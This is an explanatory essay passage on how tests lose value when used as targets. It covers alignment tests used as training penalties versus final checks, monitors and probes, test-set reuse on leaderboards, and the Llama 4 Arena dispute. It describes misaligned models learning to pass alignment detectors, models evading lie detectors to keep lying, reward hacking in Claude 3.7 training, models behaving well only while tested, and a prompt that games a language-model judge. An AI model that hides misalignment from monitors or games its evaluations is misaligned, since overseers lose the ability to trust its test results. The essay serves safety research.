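The best weight also depends on who does the gaming. On a shopping site, the sellers of poor products may be the most likely to buy fake reviews, which pushes their ratings up towards those of good products. If there is only a little of this, the best weight can be above 1, because the site has to spread the ratings back out, but it is still below the fixed point. The gain from commitment can also be far larger than in the example. With a correlation close to −1 and the right amount of gaming, the fixed point is hardly better than ignoring the data, while the best committed rule is almost perfect.

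All these weights are for linear rules. Ball shows that when gaming ability varies enough, a nonlinear rule can beat the best linear one even with a single feature. The rule in his example penalises every value of x except two exact ones, and he does not consider it realistic.

In an appendix, Frankel and Kartik consider a simpler departure from the linear model, in which agents either pass or fail a test. Suppose half the applicants for a job are qualified and always pass. The rest can fake a pass, but doing so lowers their payoff by 0.3. The employer wants to give responsibility of 1 to qualified applicants and 0 to the others, and all applicants want as much responsibility as they can get.

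If the employer gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, everyone passes, and the average squared error is 0.5. At the fixed point everyone still passes, so a pass carries no information, and the employer gives everyone 0.5, for an error of 0.25. If the employer instead commits to 0.65 for a pass and 0.35 for a fail, faking raises an applicant's score by only 0.3. Unqualified applicants then have no net gain from faking (a slightly smaller gap would make them strictly prefer honesty), and the error drops to about 0.12.

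Under this last rule, the test identifies every qualified applicant even though its result affects what each applicant receives. The strict claim is therefore false here even as a description, because a measure can influence decisions and stay perfectly informative as long as the reward for passing is too small to make faking a pass worthwhile. The promise is also harder to keep than in the linear case, because after the test the employer knows exactly who is qualified and still has to give them 0.65 instead of 1. If applicants expected the employer to break the promise and give 1, all the unqualified ones would fake a pass.

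## An alignment test used as a training penalty or as a final check

Frankel and Kartik's employer has to take applicants as they come. An AI developer makes its own candidates, so it can choose whether a test of alignment influences how it trains a model or only whether it keeps the finished one. In 2025 Matt MacDermott argued on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, that keeping the test for the end is much the better choice. He was answering a view that leaves a developer who detects misalignment with two options, which are to stop developing AI or to train against the detector. His alternative is to throw the model away and try again. The 2026 essay *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* takes up his argument and comes to a more mixed conclusion. (CoT is short for chain of thought, the reasoning text a language model writes before its answer.)

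### A test that is right nine times in ten

In MacDermott's example, a developer has a list of training ideas, and an idea picked at random produces an aligned model 10% of the time. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. But the test is easy to evade, because for any misaligned model that fails it, there is another misaligned model with almost the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) that passes.

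Suppose the developer trains a model, tests it at the end, discards it if it fails, and starts again with another random idea. Out of 1,000 models made this way, 100 are aligned and 90 of those pass. The other 900 are misaligned, and 90 of those pass too. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned. In odds, the base rate of 1:9 times the likelihood ratio of 9 gives 1:1. The developer needs between five and six attempts on average to get a pass, but the number of models discarded along the way doesn't change the 50% chance.

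Suppose the developer instead penalises failure during training. Training changes the weights in small steps that reduce the penalty. A misaligned model that fails the test needs only a small change to pass it, so MacDermott expects training to make that change and leave the model misaligned. If every model ends up passing, the chance that a passing model is aligned is the base rate of 10%.

The 50% follows from the set-up by arithmetic, but the 10% is a guess about what training will do. MacDermott says nobody can be sure how the penalty would alter the path training takes.

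If he is right, the example supports the no-shaping version of the principle over the strict one, because a pass remains fully informative when the test is used as a final check but may become uninformative when it is used as a training penalty.

### Looking for someone who speaks French

MacDermott illustrates the difference with two people, Alice and Bob, who each want to give £1,000,000 to a French speaker. Both test whether someone can translate "I want a million pounds" into French. Alice asks passers-by on a street corner, and the first person who can do it very probably speaks French. Bob puts up a poster saying he is on the next corner and will give the money to the first person who can say the sentence in French. Anyone who reads the poster can get the translation from ChatGPT, so Bob's winner is no more likely to speak French than the average passer-by.

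The story fits the arithmetic, but Bob's test fails because his winner knows about the prize and prepares for it, which is anticipation, whereas a model in training needn't know that a test exists, just as the gardener's tomatoes didn't know about the gardener. Alice is exposed to anticipation too, because once people hear about her, they will come with the sentence ready. Similarly, keeping a test out of training protects it from training, but not from a model capable enough to recognise the test and behave well while it lasts.

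Even an uncontaminated final check may not help much. MacDermott concedes that the true base rate could be lower and the test worse than in his example. If 1% of ideas work and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a pass raises the odds of alignment from 1:99 to 2:99, or a 2% chance. He suggests that several independent detectors could together be as useful as one good one. With detectors this weak, a model would have to pass seven of them before it was more likely aligned than not.

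Seven detectors may also provide much less evidence than seven independent ones would. *Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026) makes this point about convincing but false results that scientists produce with generative AI. Positive results that share a weakness tend to occur together, so the total evidence levels off as their number grows.

### When the candidates share a cause

In the thought experiment, each of the developer's ideas has an independent 10% chance of working. A reader of MacDermott's post objected that real ideas probably succeed or fail together, because many will work if alignment is fairly easy and hardly any will if it is hard. MacDermott agreed, but thought that testing would still be useful if alignment is easy, because some ideas would fail even then.

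How much this changes the result depends on how many models failed before one passed. If we are equally likely to be in an easy world, where 50% of ideas work, or a hard world, where 1% do, a random idea has a 25.5% chance of working. With a test as good as before, if the first model tested passes, it has about a 75% chance of being aligned.

The probabilities are quite different if five models fail and the sixth passes. In the easy world half of all models fail the test, so the chance of five failures in a row is about 3%. In the hard world 89% fail, so the chance is about 56%. After five failures the developer should therefore assign the easy world a probability of only 5%. The sixth model has a 3.6% chance of being aligned before it is tested, and passing raises that to 25%.

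| Failures before the first pass | Probability of the easy world after those failures | Chance that the passing model is aligned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 75% |
| 1 | 36% | 67% |
| 2 | 24% | 57% |
| 5 | 5% | 25% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 9% |

A pass multiplies the odds by 9 in every row, so the test has not deteriorated. The developer's estimate of the whole list of ideas has changed. A developer who always keeps trying ideas until one passes gets an aligned model 90% of the time in the easy world and 8% in the hard one, or slightly under half the time overall. Anyone who treated the tries as independent would claim 75%, regardless of the number of failures.

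### Tries that nobody reports

Outsiders often hear about the pass but not the failures. To see how badly this can mislead them, suppose that 20 candidates come from one recipe and either all of them are aligned or none are. The probability that they are aligned is 10%, as at the start, and the test still errs independently on each candidate. The developer tests all 20 and announces that one of them passed.

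If the candidates are aligned, at least one will almost certainly pass. If they are misaligned, each has a 10% chance of passing, so the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. The likelihood ratio of "at least one of 20 passed" is therefore about 1.14 instead of 9, and the announcement raises the probability of alignment from 10% to 11%. An outsider who assumes that the developer tested only one model will put that probability at 50%.

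The complete record would have been far more informative. In a batch of 20, about 18 candidates would pass if they were aligned, and about two if they were misaligned. One pass and 19 failures would therefore leave almost no doubt that the whole batch was misaligned. Because the developer left out the failures, the reported pass looks like weak evidence of alignment instead.

*Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) includes a formula for the probability that a finding is true when several teams test the same hypothesis and at least one reports a positive result. In its example, about ten of 100,000 gene variants are linked to schizophrenia. A study detects a real link 60% of the time and reports a link 5% of the time when there is none. One positive study raises the probability of a link from 1 in 10,000 to 12 in 10,000. If ten teams run the study and at least one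 gets a positive result, Ioannidis gives the probability as 1.5 in 10,000. His formula yields about 2.5, but either figure means that a positive result from at least one of ten teams provides much weaker evidence than a positive result from a single study.

The likelihood ratio of 9 was correct for a single test of a model chosen beforehand, but the outsider applied it to the event that some model out of many passed. Kamitani and Shirakawa also attribute the error to this misapplication. Someone who knows the number of tries can correct for it. With a false pass rate of 10%, at least one false pass is more likely than not after seven tries on misaligned candidates.

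The similarity of the candidates matters as much as their number. In MacDermott's set-up the ideas are independent, so the failure of other models gives no information about the one that passed, and concealing 19 failures would do no harm.

Retesting the model that passed also helps. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, show that replication makes a reported finding more likely to be true. They cite a survey of links between genes and common diseases in which only six of the 166 associations that researchers had studied at least three times were consistently replicated. In the example with 20 candidates, if the model that passed also passed a fresh test, the probability that it is aligned would rise from 11% to 53%, and another pass would raise it to 91%. These figures assume that the tests' errors are independent and that the developer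 reports the result either way. A model that passed because the test doesn't cover the situations in which it misbehaves will keep passing.

### Learning from the failures

So far, the developer has learned only that a model failed. Real developers also look at what went wrong and change something. MacDermott acknowledges this, noting that people who check models against held-out data use earlier scores to choose what to try next. He still thinks a good deal of this process amounts to trying things at random, and that it spoils a test much less than training on it does.

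Suppose the test catches models that lie to users about failed tasks. The developer adds training examples in which a model admits to such failures, and later models stop lying about failed tasks but still lie about other things. If changes like this raise the pass rate of misaligned models from 10% to 50%, the likelihood ratio drops from 9 to 1.8. If 10% of models are aligned, a model that passes then has about a 17% chance of being aligned. This can happen without the developer penalising models for failing the test or intending to cheat.

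In this example the share of models that pass rises from 18% to 54%. It would also have risen to 54% if the developer had found the real cause of the lying, and so raised the base rate of alignment from 10% to 55% without affecting the test. In that case, a pass would mean a 92% chance of alignment. The developer cannot tell from the pass rate alone which of these has happened.

Filtering independent candidates means discarding some models, but it doesn't reduce the value of a pass. Unreported tries on identical candidates cut that value from 50% to 11%, though anyone who obtains the full log can correct for this. Feedback cuts it to 17% in this example, and a complete log of passes and failures would not reveal the loss, because feedback changes the false pass rate itself.

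Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes a strategy for aligning early human-level systems in which the developer audits a model several times during fine-tuning, the later stage of training that shapes its behaviour. When an audit finds a warning sign, the developer looks for the cause, rewinds the training as far as necessary, changes something and tries again. Anthropic gives a limited example from its work on Claude 3.7. Tests of partly trained versions found signs of reward hacking on coding tasks, meaning that the model was earning reward without doing the task as intended. Changes to the fine-tuning reduced the problem but did not remove it.

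According to the essay, each pass through the loop adds a little selection pressure against the audits. It suggests that a developer with many excellent and varied audits might repeat the loop thousands of times without much harm, while a developer with only two or three could fail after a handful of passes. The number of passes a developer can tolerate also depends on how likely misalignment was to begin with, which is why Anthropic calls any such estimate uncertain. If models keep failing in the same way, the essay recommends changing the plan, which the arithmetic of shared causes would also support.

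To check whether the false pass rate has changed, researchers who know all the audits can deliberately build a misaligned model and try to get it through. If they succeed, the audits need work, but failure is weaker evidence that the audits work, because the researchers can try only the kinds of misalignment they think of.

### The case for training on a proxy

A reply on the same forum, the essay that makes the choice depend on the proxy, starts from the rule that MacDermott used and writes it out for any method of training:

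final odds of alignment = base odds × likelihood ratio of a pass

The base odds and the likelihood ratio both depend on how the developer trains the model. MacDermott keeps the base rate at 10% and asks what happens to the likelihood ratio. But training on the test may also raise the base rate. If it multiplies the base odds by more than it divides the likelihood ratio, a model that passes is more likely to be aligned than it would be without the penalty. In his example, a penalty that makes the test useless still has this effect if it raises the base rate above 50%. A penalty that lowers the likelihood ratio from 9 to 3 has it if the base rate rises above 25%.

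According to the reply, a penalty could produce more aligned models even when every model learns to pass, because the test is informative early in training. Its example is a test that asks a model, "are you aligned?" The developer trains a weak model, asks the question, and starts again if the answer isn't yes. A weak model may not be good at deceiving, so its answer carries some information. Once a model answers yes, the developer continues with training that is easier for honest models than for dishonest ones, and penalises any other answer to the question. By the end, the model can say yes whatever its aims are, so its answer is no longer informative. But if values that form early tend to persist, more of the finished models will be aligned than if the developer had never asked. The reply compares this with tests of character that work on children but not on adults.

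It also disputes how much follows from the near twins. Suppose the rest of the training objective already scores the failing twin 10 units better. A 1-unit penalty for failing will hardly matter. The penalty will also hardly matter if the objective scores the passing twin 10 units better, because the model would have passed anyway. A small penalty can push many models from visible to invisible misalignment only when the objective scores the twins almost equally. Even then, the result depends on whether training could also easily reach an aligned model.

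A badly chosen proxy can make both terms worse. The reply mentions a test that rewards models for confessing to few mistakes. Training on this test favours a misaligned model that denies everything over a mostly aligned model that admits its small faults. If misaligned models pass more often than aligned ones, the likelihood ratio is below 1, and a developer would do better to accept the first model than to keep filtering.

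The cost of retraining also matters. In the reply's hypothetical example, each training run costs $10 billion. At MacDermott's pass rate of 18%, a developer would spend about $56 billion on average to get one model that passes. A developer who can afford only one run can't retry, and may care more about the chance that this run produces an aligned model.

The reply recommends that developers who can afford throwaway runs use the test to identify and drop bad training ideas, which it says beats retrying at random. This is right when misaligned models pass only by luck. If one idea in ten always produces aligned models and the other nine never do, an idea whose models pass twice in a row has a 90% chance of being the good one. But if one of the nine bad ideas produces misaligned models that always pass, that chance falls to about 43%, and requiring a third pass doesn't improve it.

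The disagreement is about how models acquire their aims. MacDermott treats the idea that the developer draws as settling whether the model is aligned, so pressure from the test only turns misaligned models that fail into misaligned models that pass. According to the reply, alignment depends on the course of training, and the test is one influence among many. Ordinary training already contains rough proxies for alignment, so a developer has no untouched base rate to preserve. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes Neel Nanda making a similar point, that all model training applies pressure to some proxy for desired behaviour.

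Neither picture can be right for every test. Which one is right depends on whether a model, at the stage when the pressure applies, can pass more easily by becoming aligned or by hiding its misalignment. The principle also gives less guidance here than it did for exam scores, because it concerns how informative the measure is, and a developer might reasonably give up a good test for a better model.

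### An experiment with lie detectors

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested what happens when a lie detector influences training. They simulated raters who tended to prefer a lie to the truth unless the detector flagged it, and trained language models on the resulting preferences. Training therefore tended to reward lies that the detector missed.

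Some of the models learned to evade the detector and lied in more than 85% of their answers, while others became mostly honest. Models were more likely to become honest when the detector caught a larger share of lies, when the training method gave them less room to explore, and when training kept them closer to an honest starting point. With a method that allowed little exploration, the rate of lying stayed below 25% at realistic levels of detector accuracy.

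These results are evidence against MacDermott's general claim that training against a misalignment detector is doomed. They don't justify much confidence in the practice either, because the same basic procedure produced both kinds of model. The largest model was small by current standards, all the models had already learned to be fairly honest, and the experiments counted only direct contradictions of information in the conversation as lies. Cundy and Gleave are unsure whether the approach would work on much more capable models, and recommend additional monitoring with detectors that weren't used in training.

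### Holding some tests back

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* proposes a similar division. Developers should train on some proxies and keep others for evaluation, and the essay treats the choice of which to use where as an open research question. (The choice is especially contentious for the model's reasoning text.)

Two tests illustrate the trade-off: an interview with the model and a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. Suppose each test is right 90% of the time, their errors are independent, and 10% of models are aligned. If the developer keeps both tests out of training and requires a model to pass both, a model that passes has a 90% chance of being aligned, but only 9% of models pass. If training on the interview made it useless as a test but raised the share of aligned models to 30%, the developer would rely on the probe alone. A model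 that passed would then have a 79% chance of being aligned, and 34% of models would pass.

With money for three runs, a developer who holds both tests back from training gets an aligned model 22% of the time, a misaligned one 2% of the time, and otherwise no model. Training on the interview changes these figures to 57% and 15%. A developer who can accept having no model should hold both tests back. One who expects to release a model regardless, or who fears that a less careful competitor will release one, may prefer to train on the interview.

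All of this depends on the probe staying independent of the interview. In the example, if training on the interview also taught misaligned models to get past the probe half the time, a model that passed the probe would have a 44% chance of being aligned instead of 79%, even though nobody had trained on the probe. Nanda expects that if a developer trains against a fixed probe, a new probe trained afterwards will probably still work. He is more worried about retraining the probe every hundred steps or so, because the model may then learn representations that no probe can easily read.

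## Test sets and leaderboards that developers query repeatedly

Keeping a probe out of training does little good if the developer reads its results after every run and changes the next run accordingly. For decades, machine-learning researchers have kept test sets out of training but repeatedly used the scores to design new models. In theory, this can make the scores worthless, but two 2019 studies of heavily used test sets found much less damage than is theoretically possible.

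Most of the theory concerns classifiers, programs that sort items into classes, such as photographs into cats and dogs. In a machine-learning contest on Kaggle, participants can download the test items but not their labels. They submit a list of guesses, and a public leaderboard shows each team's best score so far. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, studied how much participants can learn about the hidden labels from these scores.

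A participant with unlimited submissions can learn all the labels of a 10,000-item yes/no test in about 10,000 submissions by changing one answer at a time and watching whether the score goes up or down. Kaggle limits how often people can submit, but there are much quicker ways to inflate a score.

### Choosing classifiers before or after seeing scores

Suppose a developer fixes k classifiers in advance and then tests them all on the same n items. A classifier's true accuracy is its accuracy on an endless supply of similar items, and its score differs from this only through luck in the draw of items. The chance that any of the k scores is off by more than ε is at most 2k·exp(−2ε²n). With 10,000 items, we can be 95% sure that a single score is within 1.4 percentage points of the true accuracy. The margin is 2.2 points for all 400 scores if there are 400 classifiers, and 3.0 points if there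 are a million. The error grows very slowly with the number of classifiers, since it is of order √(log k / n).

This formula covers developers who test many finished models and report only the highest-scoring one, as in the earlier example of 20 candidates. It no longer applies when earlier scores influence later classifiers, such as when a developer revises a safety fix after each score, because the later classifiers then depend on the particular items in the test set. The error can then reach the order of √(k/n). For 400 classifiers and 10,000 items, √(k/n) is 0.2, while √(log k / n) is about 0.024.

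### Four hundred random submissions

Blum and Hardt's attack shows how the larger error arises. Suppose a test has 10,000 yes/no items that count towards the public score, and 10,000 more that the organiser scores only after the competition. A participant fills in 400 answer sheets by tossing a coin for every item. Each sheet's public score is typically half a percentage point above or below 50%.

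The participant submits all 400 sheets. If a sheet scores below half, the participant swaps every yes and no on it, which turns a score of 49.6% into 50.4%. The sheets then score 50.4% on average. Finally, the participant builds a new sheet from the majority answer to each item across the 400 sheets.

On any public item, an average of 201.6 of the 400 sheets are now right, with a standard deviation of 10. Those 1.6 votes above half make the majority right on about 56% of the public items. On the other 10,000 items the votes are still coin tosses, so the final sheet's true accuracy is 50%.

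| Random submissions | Expected score of the best single sheet | Expected score of the majority sheet | True accuracy of either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51.3% | 53.2% | 50% |
| 400 | 51.5% | 56.3% | 50% |
| 1,600 | 51.7% | 62.5% | 50% |

Picking the best single sheet is a filter, and quadrupling the number of sheets hardly changes the result. The majority sheet uses feedback, and its false gain roughly doubles each time. (Blum and Hardt discard the low-scoring sheets instead of inverting them, which would give about 54.5% for 400 submissions.)

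The participant never saw a label and needed to know only whether each sheet scored above or below half, so rounding the scores is a weak defence. The attack provably works even if each reported score is wrong by as much as 1/√n, which is one percentage point here. Kaggle at the time rounded to five decimal places, which changed scores by far less.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to tell participants less. Their algorithm, the Ladder, works as follows:

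1. Compute the accuracy of each new submission on the test set.
2. If it beats the best score reported so far by more than a margin η, round it to the nearest multiple of η, report it, and treat it as the new best score.
3. Otherwise, report the old best score again.

Accuracy cannot rise above 100%, so with a margin of five percentage points a participant sees at most about 20 improvements, however many submissions they make. They learn only when the improvements came and how large they were, which limits the number of possible histories of results. Blum and Hardt list every classifier the participant might submit under any of those histories. The list is long, but it does not depend on the test items, so the formula for classifiers fixed in advance applies to it.

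With a suitable margin, the best score the Ladder reports is very likely to differ from the true accuracy of the best submission by at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), even if the participant is trying to cheat. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no practical algorithm can accurately score many more than n² classifiers when the participant chooses each one after seeing earlier scores. The Ladder avoids this limit because it guarantees accuracy only for the best score so far.

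The guarantee is loose for tests of ordinary size. For 400 submissions and 10,000 items, it allows an error of about 16 percentage points at 95% confidence, much more than the six points that the majority sheet gained. But the error bound grows slowly with the number of submissions, reaching only about 19 points for a million.

The Ladder's drawback is that participants learn nothing about a submission that falls short of the margin, even if it is a real improvement. A five-point margin would hide almost all the progress in a mature competition. Blum and Hardt therefore also offer a version without a preset margin, in which a new submission must beat the old best by more than one standard error of the difference between them. If two classifiers differ in correctness on 4% of 10,000 items, that margin is about 0.2 percentage points, or 20 items. They describe this rule as mainly heuristic,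 and their proof covers the fixed-margin version.

In their experiment, the self-adjusting version withstood the majority-vote attack on a test with 4,000 public labels. The attacker could now tell only which random sheets had set a new record. Even without a margin, only six or seven of 400 random sheets would set one on average, which leaves the attacker very few sheets to combine.

Blum and Hardt also reran a Kaggle competition with 1,785 valid submissions from 200 teams. The Ladder changed only a few places in the top ten, and the differences were not statistically significant. Kaggle's own leaderboard had shown little overfitting (scoring well only on the particular test items) in that competition, so the result shows that the Ladder did little harm there, but not that it was needed.

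A participant with several accounts can collect more information than the Ladder is designed to release. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so if someone has ten accounts, the organiser needs a test set about ten times as large. Blum and Hardt suggest running a separate Ladder for each place on the leaderboard instead of for each team, which does not rely on people keeping to one account.

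The Ladder fits poorly with the strict version of the non-targetability principle because its score still causally affects selection. The score determines who is at the top of the leaderboard, and participants still build on whatever it rewarded. The Ladder protects the score by limiting how much information participants get from it.

### The reusable holdout

An analyst may want an answer about every classifier, not only the best one. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed an algorithm called Thresholdout for this purpose. The analyst can examine the training data freely but can reach the holdout, their term for the test set, only through the algorithm:

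1. Choose a threshold T, and a budget B for the number of times the algorithm may reveal a discrepancy.
2. For each classifier, compute its accuracy on the training set and on the holdout.
3. If the difference between the two is below T, after adding some random noise to the threshold, report the training accuracy.
4. If the difference is larger, report the holdout accuracy with fresh noise added, and reduce B by one.
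5. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

Suppose the threshold T is one percentage point. If a classifier scores 90.0% in training and 89.6% on the holdout, the analyst will usually receive 90.0% and learn only that the two scores are close. If a classifier scores 97% in training and 88% on the holdout, it has overfitted the training data. The analyst then receives a figure near 88%, and the budget shrinks.

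The noise comes from differential privacy, a set of techniques for publishing statistics about a group without exposing any individual in it. Because no single holdout item has much effect on the answers, the analyst cannot learn enough to tailor a classifier to particular items. Dwork and colleagues prove that every answer is very likely to be close to the true accuracy until the budget runs out. Only questions that reveal overfitting use up the budget, so the total number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, provided that the budget grows more slowly than the square of that size.

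This protection requires a large holdout. To give an analyst 400 answers that are all within five percentage points of the truth, with 95% confidence and a budget of ten discrepancies, the theorem's constants require about 64 million items. Using a fresh test set for each question would take fewer than 800,000 in total. The algorithm needs less data than fresh test sets only when there are far more questions. For a million questions, the theorem requires about 112 million items, while fresh test sets would need about 3.5 billion. These are worst-case requirements, and the algorithm may work with much less data in practice. But an analyst who often overfits the training data will use up the budget and lose access to the holdout.

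### New test sets for two old benchmarks

Most researchers used neither algorithm. They put test sets online and tuned their models on them directly. Two of the most popular test sets were CIFAR-10, which contains tiny pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested a decade of models on new test sets that nobody had been able to tune on.

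The researchers rebuilt the tests as faithfully as they could, collecting new pictures from the original sources and reusing the original labelling instructions. For ImageNet, the pictures were photographs uploaded to Flickr in about the same years as the originals. Two of the researchers labelled the CIFAR-10 pictures, a job students had done for the original test. For ImageNet, they hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, as the original team had. The new CIFAR-10 test had 2,000 pictures and the new ImageNet test had 10,000.

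Every model did worse on the new pictures, with accuracy falling by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. One of the best ImageNet models dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. Random variation in which pictures were drawn could explain only about one point of these drops.

However, the models' ranking hardly changed. AlexNet, an influential early network, came 64th on both the old and the new ImageNet tests, and the best model on the old test came third on the new one. The gaps between models also grew. On CIFAR-10, each additional percentage point of accuracy on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one, so models that scored 90% and 95% on the old test would be expected to score about 79% and 88% on the new one. On ImageNet, the ratio was 1.1.

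Later models' scores fell less on the new test than earlier models' scores did. Overfitting through repeated use should have produced the opposite pattern, because later models had benefited from more years of tuning on the old test and their scores should have contained more false gains.

Recht and colleagues think that the new pictures were slightly harder. To check this for ImageNet, they built three test sets from the same pool of correctly labelled photographs, varying how often Mechanical Turk workers had picked each photograph as an example of its class. On the set with an average picking rate of 73%, accuracy was about 12 points lower than on the original test. At 85% it was 3 points lower, and at 93% it was 2 points higher. The way the researchers chose photographs could therefore move scores by about 14 points, even if nobody had tuned a model to the original test.

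Their results do not rule out the possibility that tuning inflated the scores of all models, old and new, by the same amount, because that would leave the ranking and the gaps unchanged. To detect such inflation, they would have needed a second test set drawn at random from the same pool as the original and then withheld for years, and they knew of none.

### Scores that Kaggle kept private

Kaggle competitions come close to providing such a set. The organiser randomly divides the test items into a public part, which feeds the leaderboard, and a private part, which decides the winners. Participants don't see their private scores until the competition ends. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the public and private scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

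In most of the competitions, the public score was a good guide to the private one. Of the 34 that used plain accuracy, 29 had average differences between the two scores within about two percentage points, in either direction. The other five had larger differences, but they also had obvious faults. One had not split its test items at random, and another had recorded its roughly 4,000 test items from only seven people. The remaining three had public or private test sets of only 90 to 209 items.

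Roelofs and colleagues found more signs of possible overfitting among the top submissions. In a competition to predict insurance purchases, with 24,532 submissions and 59,657 public items, the public scores of the best tenth of submissions overstated their private scores by about one percentage point. If one person had used all those submissions for the majority-vote attack on a yes/no test of that size, the false gain would have been about 20 points. In a speech recognition competition, the best submissions scored about one point higher on the private items than on the public ones, which overfitting cannot explain.

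A finer statistical test found that gaps larger than chance would produce were more common among the best submissions than among teams' first attempts. This is consistent with mild overfitting, but many teams used similar software, so their errors were not independent. The study recommends test sets of at least 10,000 items as a reasonable precaution.

Kaggle's public and private test items come from the same pool and are divided at random, so its results are better evidence about repeated use than the rebuilt image tests. But Kaggle's rules also discourage overfitting. The private items decide the prize, so a team that tailors its model to the public items gains nothing and may lose. Researchers who publish results on a benchmark with a single public test set don't have this incentive. The Kaggle results are therefore most informative about cases where developers expect an independent check.

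### Why repeated use did so little damage

The bound of order √(k/n) describes the worst case, which a developer reaches only by combining submissions to exploit their scores. Most researchers want a better classifier and use the score to check whether they have one.

Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers may also follow something like the Ladder without meaning to. If they pay attention only when a new model clearly beats the previous best, they ignore most of the small differences that the attack uses.

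Another possibility is that the models were too similar for their number to matter much. Researchers trained them on the same data with similar methods and discarded any that did badly in training. A lucky fit is much less likely among 400 nearly identical classifiers than among 400 unrelated ones. Recht and colleagues noticed that many networks made the same errors on CIFAR-10, which fits this explanation, but they had little evidence favoring it over the informal Ladder.

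The number of classes may also matter. A participant who learns that an answer to a yes/no item is wrong also knows the right one, whereas with 1,000 classes 999 possibilities remain. In *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) prove that with k submissions, n items and m classes, the worst possible bias is of order √(k/(mn)) or k/n, whichever is larger, apart from logarithmic factors. For 400 submissions, 10,000 items and 1,000 classes, that reduces the order of the bias from 0.2 to 0.04. The number of classes cannot explain good results on yes/no tasks.

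These explanations all depend on how people behaved or what they were testing. A test set could lose its protection if developers automated the search, looked at every small difference in score, or tried a much wider variety of models.

### What carries over to language models

Moritz Hardt, who took part in most of the work described above, reviews the subject in a book, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), and in an essay of the same name for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. He concludes that benchmarks have been reliable for ranking models but not for measuring how accurate a model is. Rankings on CIFAR-10 largely match those on ImageNet. The main ImageNet-era designs also kept their order when researchers trained them from scratch on ImageNot, a collection of noisy web images built to be as unlike ImageNet as possible in everything but size.

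Hardt doubts that this stability extends to language models. Developers train them on huge amounts of text from the web, so outsiders cannot tell how much of a test, or of material like it, was in a model's training data. A worse model may rank first because it was trained on more of this material. He proposes briefly training every model on the same material for the task before testing it. This would make the comparison fairer, but it measures how good a model can become after the extra training, which may not be what a buyer of the finished model wants to know.

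Language-model benchmarks also tend to combine many tasks into one ranking, and combined rankings can be unstable. Suppose model A beats model B on three of five tasks and loses on the other two. A's average place is 1.4 and B's is 1.6, so A leads. Now add a weak model C that comes last on the three tasks A wins and between B and A on the other two. A's average place worsens to 1.8 while B's stays at 1.6, so B takes the lead although neither A nor B has changed. According to Hardt, adding weak models to popular multi-task benchmarks can reorder the leading models in this way, and a wider range of tasks makes a ranking more sensitive to such irrelevant changes.

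Neither problem comes from developers querying a test too often, so Hardt's argument is not evidence that adaptive overfitting is worse for language models. It is still a reason not to assume that ImageNet's good record will repeat itself.

Another difference is that a language model often does the scoring. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system that reported defects and gave written reasons, which had to satisfy a language-model judge. A revised prompt adopted vocabulary that the judge scored favorably, with no change to the weights of the model that wrote the reasons. The share of reasons that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the share of reported defects that were real did not improve.

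This is a single case from Wahi's earlier work, not a controlled experiment, but it involves a kind of error that the theory of test-set reuse does not cover. The majority sheet scored well because it fitted 10,000 particular items, and new items would have shown that. The revised prompt exploited a fault in the judge, so it would probably have passed on new items too if the same judge scored them. The Ladder and Thresholdout protect only against luck in the choice of items, so they would have reported the gain as real.

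## Choosing the best of several model versions: Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena

The judge in Wahi's case was a language model that favoured certain words. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard for language models, the judges are members of the public, who also have preferences. In 2025 a dispute arose over how much developers gain on the leaderboard by testing many versions of a model in private and publishing the score of only one.

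A visitor to the Arena types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons, turns the votes into scores, and the gap between two models' scores predicts how often one will beat the other. The scale resembles the Elo ratings used in chess, where a player with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time. Because the method accounts for each opponent's strength, it can compare two models that have never been paired.

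### The version Meta ranked and the version it released

Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* announced a new family of models on 5 April 2025. Meta advertised an Arena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" of one of them, Llama 4 Maverick. That was just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. Users soon noticed that Maverick behaved differently on the Arena than elsewhere. Interconnects' *Llama 4* pointed out that this was because the ranked model was not the one Meta had released, as Meta's own wording showed.

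The ranked version gave longer and more heavily formatted answers with many emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*. The released version came 32nd when the Arena tested it. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, said Meta should have made clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit" (reported in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*).

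The score of 1417 may have been accurate for the experimental version, but it misled people because they took it as evidence about a different model.

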